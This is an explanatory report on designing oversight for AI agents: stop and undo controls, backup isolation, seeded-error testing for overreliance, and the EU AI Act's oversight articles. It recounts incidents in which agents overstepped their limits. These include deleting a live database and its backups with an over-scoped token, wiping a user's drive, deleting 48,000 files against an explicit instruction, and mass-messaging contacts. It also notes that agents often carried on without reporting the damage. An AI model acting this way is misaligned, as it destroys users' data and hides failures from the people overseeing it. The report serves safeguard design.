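Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says that it "reportedly tried to delete" them. Yue needed to know whether the emails had been deleted as soon as the agent stopped, because a deleted message may be recoverable for only a limited time.

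The first two guarantees can conflict with how people run agents. If an agent runs on a user's home computer, she may be unable to reach it from her phone when the connection between them fails. The designer could let her withdraw the agent's access at the email service, which she can reach from anywhere. The designer could also give the agent permission for only five minutes at a time and renew it automatically while the connection works, so that the agent loses access within five minutes of a failure.

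Stopping at the wrong moment can also do damage. If the clinic's assistant moves an appointment by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one, a stop between the two steps leaves the patient with neither. The booking software should treat the move as one action and stop only before or after it. Similarly, cars that follow Regulation 157 slow down under control, because cutting the power at 120 km/h would be more dangerous than carrying on.

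After the secretary presses "Stop", the assistant's software might show:

> Stopped at 2.06 p.m. 12 letters sent, 78 cancelled. Nothing else is waiting.
> See the 12 families / Write a correction

### Ways to undo an action

The secretary could have avoided the correction if the mail server had held each letter for ten minutes before sending it. She would have seen the wrong date while all 90 letters were still in the outbox. Delayed sending postpones the effect, whereas other kinds of undo rely on a copy of what was there before.

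| Method | What it keeps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed sending | The message, until the delay ends | Nobody looks at the outbox in time |
| Recycle bin | Deleted items, for a set period | The agent uses a command that bypasses the bin |
| Snapshot | All the files as they were at one moment | Restoring it also removes good work done since |
| Backup the agent can't reach | A separate copy under another account | The copy is out of date, or already contains the mistake |

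Briefly delaying outgoing messages can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single message. Root.cz describes a software engineer, Chris Boyd, whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and random contacts after he connected it to his phone's messaging service. An outbox that held messages for ten minutes and paused after the first 20 would have given him a chance to see what was happening.

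Recycle bins protect people who delete files by hand better than they protect an agent's users. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's cache when it deleted everything on a user's drive. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed, according to Wang and colleagues. A recycle bin shouldn't count as a safeguard if it works only when the agent chooses the right command. The storage system should keep deleted items whatever command the agent uses.

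Snapshots don't have this weakness, but restoring one can erase later work. Suppose the assistant renames 350 forms at noon and the secretary corrects 12 of them by hand that afternoon. Restoring a snapshot taken just before the renaming would bring back the old names but also erase her corrections. A list of old and new names would let the software reverse only the renaming, so a product may need both.

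Zhong and colleagues found that many users had no earlier version to restore. Among the reports of misused files that included information on recovery, 23% described a total loss and 17% a partial one. Recovery took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in only 31%. People are more likely to write publicly about a permanent loss, so these figures probably overstate how often such losses happen.

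The YoloFS file system takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files have changed. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, so the agents left them, but YoloFS still held them back for the user to reject. The result is promising, but the test was small and designed by the system's own developers. By contrast, in 68% of the publicly reported cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

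Undo also has to remain available until someone discovers the mistake. Most users in the reports noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later, and 8% never did. Davidov recovered his wife's photographs because Apple kept deleted files for 30 days and he looked within that time. If the school's assistant archives a form in June that nobody needs until September, 30 days won't be enough. Keeping everything longer takes more storage and can conflict with a parent's request to erase a record.

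Some effects can't be undone. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the misuse in the reports. Once someone has read a password, restoring a file doesn't help, and the user can only limit the damage by changing the password. Similarly, the eye clinic can correct a text message with a second one, but it can't restore the day off a patient has already booked from work.

### When the backups go too

PocketOS lost its live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues report that the company was using a Cursor coding agent for a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of a system. The agent had an access token that the company had created for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. The agent used it to delete the database and every backup of the storage volume.

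Nine seconds may not have been enough time for someone watching the PocketOS agent to intervene. They would have had to read the command, realise that a token for managing domains could reach live data, and then find the stop control. Drivers in the experiments took over in less than three seconds, but they had a warning or could see a hazard, and they already knew where the brake was. Stopping the agent might not have prevented the deletion anyway, because the hosting service could have completed a request it had already accepted.

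The backups failed because the same token could delete them. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, and backups that no token held by the agent could alter or delete. The hosting service could also have kept the deleted database for a few days before erasing it, which would have protected customers who didn't know how much their tokens allowed.

In September 2026, a developer lost about 48,000 files in a similar way. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* bases its account on his Reddit post, which is no longer online. He had told Claude Code to copy his files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to clear out an old test folder containing 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted those files.

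It removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, including 48,218 live files that should have stayed. At roughly 500 files a second, a developer who pressed "Stop" after ten seconds would still have lost about 5,000.

The cleanup also destroyed the developer's version history. He used Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, and it kept those versions on the same computer. The list of file names survived, so he could still use Git to see which files he had lost, but their contents were gone.

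Many Reddit users blamed him for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub. A remote copy would have helped, but only if the agent couldn't overwrite it. An agent with permission to update the project on GitHub may also be able to replace its history. It is safer to let the agent add new versions to the remote copy but not change or delete old ones.

The developer had also given a clear and sensible instruction. The agent misunderstood what a junction was and broke that instruction, apparently without meaning to. As with Davidov's photographs, the agent would probably have reported that it was deleting a test folder, and an approval prompt based on that report would have looked harmless.

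### Matching the control to the action

A design team can choose a control for each risky action by asking three questions in order:

1. Is there time for a person to intervene? Add up how long she would take to notice the problem, understand it and reach the control, and how long the control takes to work. Use a slow response on a busy day, not the average. If the harm would come later than that, provide a takeover request or a stop control.
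2. Can someone reverse the effect? The answer is yes only if the reversal works for everyone affected, relies on data the agent can't reach, and remains possible until someone is likely to notice. If so, provide undo.
3. If neither is true, restrict the action beforehand. Remove the agent's ability to take it, limit how much it can do, or change the system so that the answer to one of the first two questions becomes yes.

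Some actions pass the first two tests and should have both controls. Undo is usually more dependable, since it doesn't require anyone to be watching at the right moment. The table applies the questions to six actions, with invented details.

| Action | Time to intervene? | Reversible? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car will reach the end of its self-driving zone in 1 km | Yes, 30 seconds at 120 km/h | No | Takeover request now, and an automatic stop if the driver doesn't respond |
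| An agent runs a two-hour analysis that costs £1 a minute | Yes | No, the school can't get the money back | Stop button on every device, showing the amount spent |
| An assistant archives 4,100 newsletters | No, it takes seconds | Yes | Undo, with a list of what moved |
| An assistant renames 350 scanned forms | No, it takes seconds | Yes, if the software keeps the old names | Undo for each name, kept until the end of the school year |
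| An assistant emails 90 families | No, it takes seconds | No | Allow only addresses on the trip list, and hold the letters for ten minutes |
| An agent deletes a database of pupils' records | No, it takes seconds | No, if it can also delete the backups | No permission to delete |

The fifth row shows how a restriction can change the answers. If the mail server holds the letters for ten minutes, the secretary has time to intervene, provided she knows they are waiting. The restriction to 90 addresses limits the harm if she doesn't look. Protected backups would similarly make the database action reversible, though the school would still lose any records added since the last backup and might have no system for several hours. It would be simpler not to give most assistants that permission.

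Classifying actions by name can put them in the wrong group. Archiving newsletters and archiving the note about a child's allergy use the same command, but the second needs a restriction because the child could be harmed before anyone moves the note back.

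## Testing whether the design makes use safer

Holding the museum letters for ten minutes protects families only if the secretary checks the outbox in that time. Every control in a risk table depends on a similar prediction about what people will do, and experiments have shown several plausible predictions to be wrong. A team can test its predictions by watching people use the product while the AI makes mistakes, and counting how many of those mistakes people fail to stop.

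### Setting up a test

The risk analysis has already identified the tasks to test. For the mailbox assistant, these include sorting messages by importance, even though archiving newsletters is far more common.

The participants should be people who would use the product, in conditions like those at work. The designers' colleagues know too much about how the assistant ranks messages to stand in for a school secretary, who would also be using it with a phone ringing and a queue at her window. If she would normally get ten minutes of training and then use the product a week later, the test should copy that.

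Next, the team adds seeded errors, known mistakes placed in the test to see whether users catch them. Without them, a fairly good assistant might make no serious mistakes during the test, and a secretary who accepted everything would look as careful as one who checked. The best seeded errors are mistakes the assistant has made before, because invented ones are often too obvious. The secretary should be able to catch each error using what she would have at work, such as the original message.

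Seeded errors should be rare and follow a run of correct outputs, as errors would in daily use. Frequent errors can put participants on their guard, as may have happened in Yan's permission study. Some errors should come from situations the system was not built for, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) stresses in its testing advice. The mailbox team could include a photograph of a handwritten note, or a message in a language the assistant handles badly. Seeded errors should not be able to cause real harm, and the team should tell participants about them afterwards.

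To compare two designs, the team assigns people to them at random and gives everyone the same tasks and errors. A third group working without the AI shows what people would have caught on their own. The team should write down beforehand which result would make it reject the new design. Otherwise it will be tempted to overlook a failure, such as one missed allergy, when the new version is faster and everybody likes it.

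### Counting the right things

Two fractions describe how well people rely on an assistant:

overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

In an invented test, the mailbox assistant labels 200 messages "can wait" and is right about 180 of them. Of the other 20, 15 would cause minor trouble if left until tomorrow, such as a missed lunch order, and five concern a child's safety. Secretaries either accept the label and leave the message, or reject it and deal with the message today. The old design shows only the label, while the new one adds a fluent summary and a reason.

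| Result | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Right labels rejected (underreliance) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Wrong labels accepted (overreliance) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 156 of 200 (78%) | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |
| Child safety messages left until tomorrow | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The new design raises trust and average accuracy, but it also leaves four times as many dangerous messages unread. Because 90% of the labels are right, average accuracy depends mostly on how often people accept the right ones. Reducing underreliance adds 27 correct decisions, while the increase in overreliance removes only four.

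Measuring overreliance would expose the problem here, but the overall rate can also miss a problem with severe errors. If secretaries using the new design had accepted four minor errors instead of eight, overreliance would have been 40% with both designs, and four child safety messages would still have waited until the next day. The team therefore needs to count severe errors separately and seed enough of them for the count to be reliable.

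Acceptance doesn't always show reliance. A secretary may leave a message because the assistant told her to, or because she read it and came to the same conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that separate these cases by asking people for their own answer first. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

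weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If the secretary guesses that the coach will take 40 minutes, the assistant's estimate is 60 and she settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Both measures require asking for an answer first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing and can change the behaviour the team wants to observe. If the real product won't ask for an initial answer, a comparison group without the AI is the better choice.

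These measures also depend on classing each output as right or wrong, but a chatbot's reply may be correct in four sentences and dangerous in the fifth. The team can divide such a reply into claims and record what the user did about each.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

A trust questionnaire measures an attitude, which Lee and See distinguish from reliance. One widely used questionnaire, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, asks people how much they agree with 12 statements about a system, such as that it is dependable or that it is deceptive. The answers can help explain behaviour. If secretaries keep rejecting correct labels, low scores would point to distrust, while high scores would suggest another cause, such as an awkward button.

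Users' answers to a questionnaire about trust can't replace observing their behaviour, because a busy secretary who distrusts the assistant may still accept its labels to save time. A questionnaire at the end of a session also produces one score for the whole system, so it can't show whether she trusted the correct labels more than the wrong ones.

People also misjudge how well they have done. In a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the mistaken belief is a reason to be wary of any evaluation that relies on asking users. Users' sense of control is also a poor measure of safety, since Yan's participants felt about equally in control under permission designs that gave them different levels of protection.

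### The Ohio State nursing study

A study published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 shows how much can depend on whether the AI is right. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten historical intensive care cases each. Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked without AI or with one of three forms of help: a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, or both.

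Participants rated how concerned they were about each patient, on a scale up to 10. They performed well if their concern was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an article about the study (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), reports that people did 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages compare scores based on the concern ratings, not the share of patients that people misjudged.

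The algorithm struggled with some cases that people working alone found easy. Its misleading predictions on those cases led participants to treat emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies, although a designer might have expected them to correct the algorithm. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues don't think laziness or deliberate delegation explains the result.

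The annotations helped little, even when the data they marked contradicted the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo saying that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A smaller or plainer display might have had less influence, but the study didn't compare ways of showing the prediction.

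Most participants were students, who may be easier to sway than experienced nurses. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how nurses in general would respond. Participants also judged past cases on a screen and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague.

### Joint activity testing

In joint activity testing, a team collects cases that range from easy to hard, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. People work through the cases with and without the AI. The team reports the results separately for each level of AI performance, because a single average could hide the failures.

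A rough calculation shows how an average can hide harm. The midpoints of the researchers' ranges are a 60% gain when the AI is right and a 108% loss when it misleads. If the AI were right in nine cases out of ten and misleading in the tenth, the average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that saw only this number would probably buy the system without learning about the loss in the tenth case. Real predictions are often only partly right, so the actual average would differ.

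Morey and colleagues also warn against just fixing each failure the test reveals. If the mailbox team finds that secretaries miss allergy notes, it could add the word "allergic" to a list that marks messages as urgent. That would fix the tested case, but secretaries might later miss a note about a seizure. A change that helps them notice when the assistant is handling a case it isn't suited to, such as a separate list of new senders, might help with both.

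The method is slower and more expensive than running an AI model on a benchmark, and designing the cases takes expertise. It doesn't always need hundreds of people, since most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. A team with less money could test fewer tasks, but it should still include cases where the AI fails.

### Is the combination better than the AI alone?

Many products have a person check the AI, assuming that the two together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

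| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

On average, AI therefore helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better. In one experiment, people distinguished bird species with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. The same experiment had people detect fake hotel reviews, which they did with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The analysis can't confirm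 this, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the stronger of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better than the stronger of the two (+0.19), although this gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

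Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI and found much the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so mistakes could remain in the rest.

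A team that plans to have people approve an AI system's decisions should therefore also measure how well the AI does alone. If it does better without human approval, the approval step may be making decisions worse. Dividing the work might help. For example, the assistant could find all the messages from new senders, and the secretary could judge which are urgent. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but this finding was exploratory.

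A reviewer may still be useful even if average accuracy is low. These analyses measure outcomes such as accuracy and quality, without giving a missed emergency more weight than a wasted minute. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten harmless answers but stops one fatal dose would lower the average, yet most hospitals would want to keep her. A team has to plant severe errors to find out which reviewers catch them.

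### What 15 users can show

If 15 secretaries each receive one seeded error and all of them catch it, the true failure rate could still be fairly high, so the result is not enough to show that the design works.

If each user has a probability p of missing the error, the chance that all 15 catch it is (1 − p)^15. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 0.18, so a design that fails for about 18% of users would still pass the test one time in 20. At 95% confidence, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 18%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

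| True failure rate | Chance that at least one of 15 users fails | Users needed to rule the rate out, if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

A test with 15 people will probably find common problems, but it is weak evidence that rare ones are absent. Giving each person 20 errors to catch is not equivalent to testing 300 people, because someone who misses one error is likely to miss similar ones. The calculation also assumes that the participants represent the eventual users, so if the team recruited only confident volunteers, even 299 successes would be little evidence about everyone else.

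Comparing two designs takes even more people. If 30% of users accept a seeded error with the old design and 20% with the new one, the team needs about 290 people per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few product teams can run tests that large for every screen. They can use small tests to find and fix problems, and keep large ones for the few steps where a failure would be severe. If no test they could run would give enough assurance about a hazard, such as an assistant's power to delete pupils' records, they can remove the hazard from the design.

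### Watching the system in use

A laboratory test can't reproduce how people use a product months later, when a secretary, for example, may have stopped reading its messages. Before buying a system, an organisation can try it on site, which *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes as a way to learn whether a tool fits local work. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce for AI agents. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviews 13 reports on systems that met its criteria for an agent, and only two evaluated nurses using one in live work.

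Overreliance is harder to measure once a system is in use, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. A team can estimate it by checking samples of accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose secretaries accept 950 of the assistant's 1,000 labels in a month and reject 50. A reviewer checks all 50 rejected labels and finds that 30 were wrong. She then checks a random sample of 100 accepted labels and finds two wrong, which suggests that about 19 of the 950 are wrong.

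The secretaries accepted 19 of the assistant's roughly 49 mistakes, so overreliance was about 39%, even though only 2% of the labels they accepted were wrong. The overreliance estimate is rough because the 2% comes from two errors in a sample of 100. That result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which puts overreliance between about 7% and 69%. Checking more of the accepted labels would narrow the range, with priority given to those for new senders, where a mistake would matter most.

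A team can also keep seeding errors after release, as long as the software catches them before they have any effect. Airports test security screeners this way by adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. For the mailbox, the team could place an invented urgent message in the low-priority folder once a month and tell the secretary about it at the end of the day. Too many invented messages would waste her time and might make her doubt real ones.

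*NAIL-G*, a framework for the use of AI in nursing, suggests other measures, including the share of recommendations that staff independently verify, the number of incidents and near misses reported, and the time taken to deal with each problem. A rise in reports may mean only that staff have become more willing to speak up. The team should also repeat its seeded tests whenever the model changes, since users who have learned one version's weaknesses may not notice that the next has different ones.

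### What regulators ask for

The FDA requires evidence of how people use many medical devices. Its 2016 guidance describes human factors validation, in which representative users carry out the critical tasks on the final design under realistic conditions. Observers record use errors and near misses, then interview participants about the causes. The guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients.

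That number comes from research on finding usability problems. In a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, groups of 15 people found an average of 97% of a product's known problems. The FDA doesn't treat 15 sessions without use errors as proof of a low failure rate, and it sets no pass mark. Manufacturers have to explain each use error and show why the remaining risk is acceptable. But if the AI in a device happens to be right every time during a test, the test can meet these expectations without revealing anything about overreliance, so manufacturers need to add the seeded errors themselves.

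Three articles of the EU AI Act deal most directly with what a system tells people and how they oversee it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of the dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out these changes.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations using them clear instructions, including the system's limitations and accuracy | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education; 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts |
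| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively | The same dates as Article 13 |
| 50 | Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it; organisations must disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marking |

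High-risk systems on the market before the later dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though special rules apply to public authorities. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* adds that providers need not tell people they are dealing with AI if this is obvious from the context. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

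The school's mailbox assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's education category concerns decisions such as admissions and grading. Articles 13 and 14 would then not apply, despite the danger of a missed allergy. Article 50 would apply if the assistant wrote to parents, but telling them that a machine wrote the reply wouldn't get the allergy note read.

### Does awareness protect anyone?

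Article 14 is unusual in naming a specific psychological bias. According to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A provider could try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual or a slide to the training.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this requirement on several grounds. The Act's drafting history doesn't explain why it names automation bias and no other bias. The duty falls on providers, but the causes of automation bias also include working conditions that only the organisation using the system controls, such as how many cases an overseer must review per hour. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a warning exists much more easily than whether overseers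 remember it when they are busy.

A more serious objection is that awareness may not change what people do. A general reminder, like a standing disclaimer, doesn't tell people which outputs to doubt, and participants in the nursing study apparently couldn't work that out themselves. Most people in the experiment on compromised agents noticed nothing wrong, although some had received strong warnings. Neither study compared overseers who had learned about automation bias with overseers who hadn't, so they don't prove that awareness is useless. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested slightly improved people's reliance on AI for logic questions, but that isn't enough evidence for a requirement meant to protect people from high-risk systems.

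Article 14 of the Act does require more than awareness. INNOQ's *Article 14* shows that the first paragraph calls for systems that people can oversee effectively, and mentions "human-machine interface tools". Overseers must also be able to override and stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring results, in which case a warning that had no effect would not be enough.

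Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 calls for human oversight but doesn't address how the AI affects the overseer's judgement. Technical standards could fill this gap before December 2027, and Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to draw on research into how people work with AI. A standard could require providers to plant errors in each critical task, give the awareness notice to half of the overseers, and publish how many errors each group accepted.
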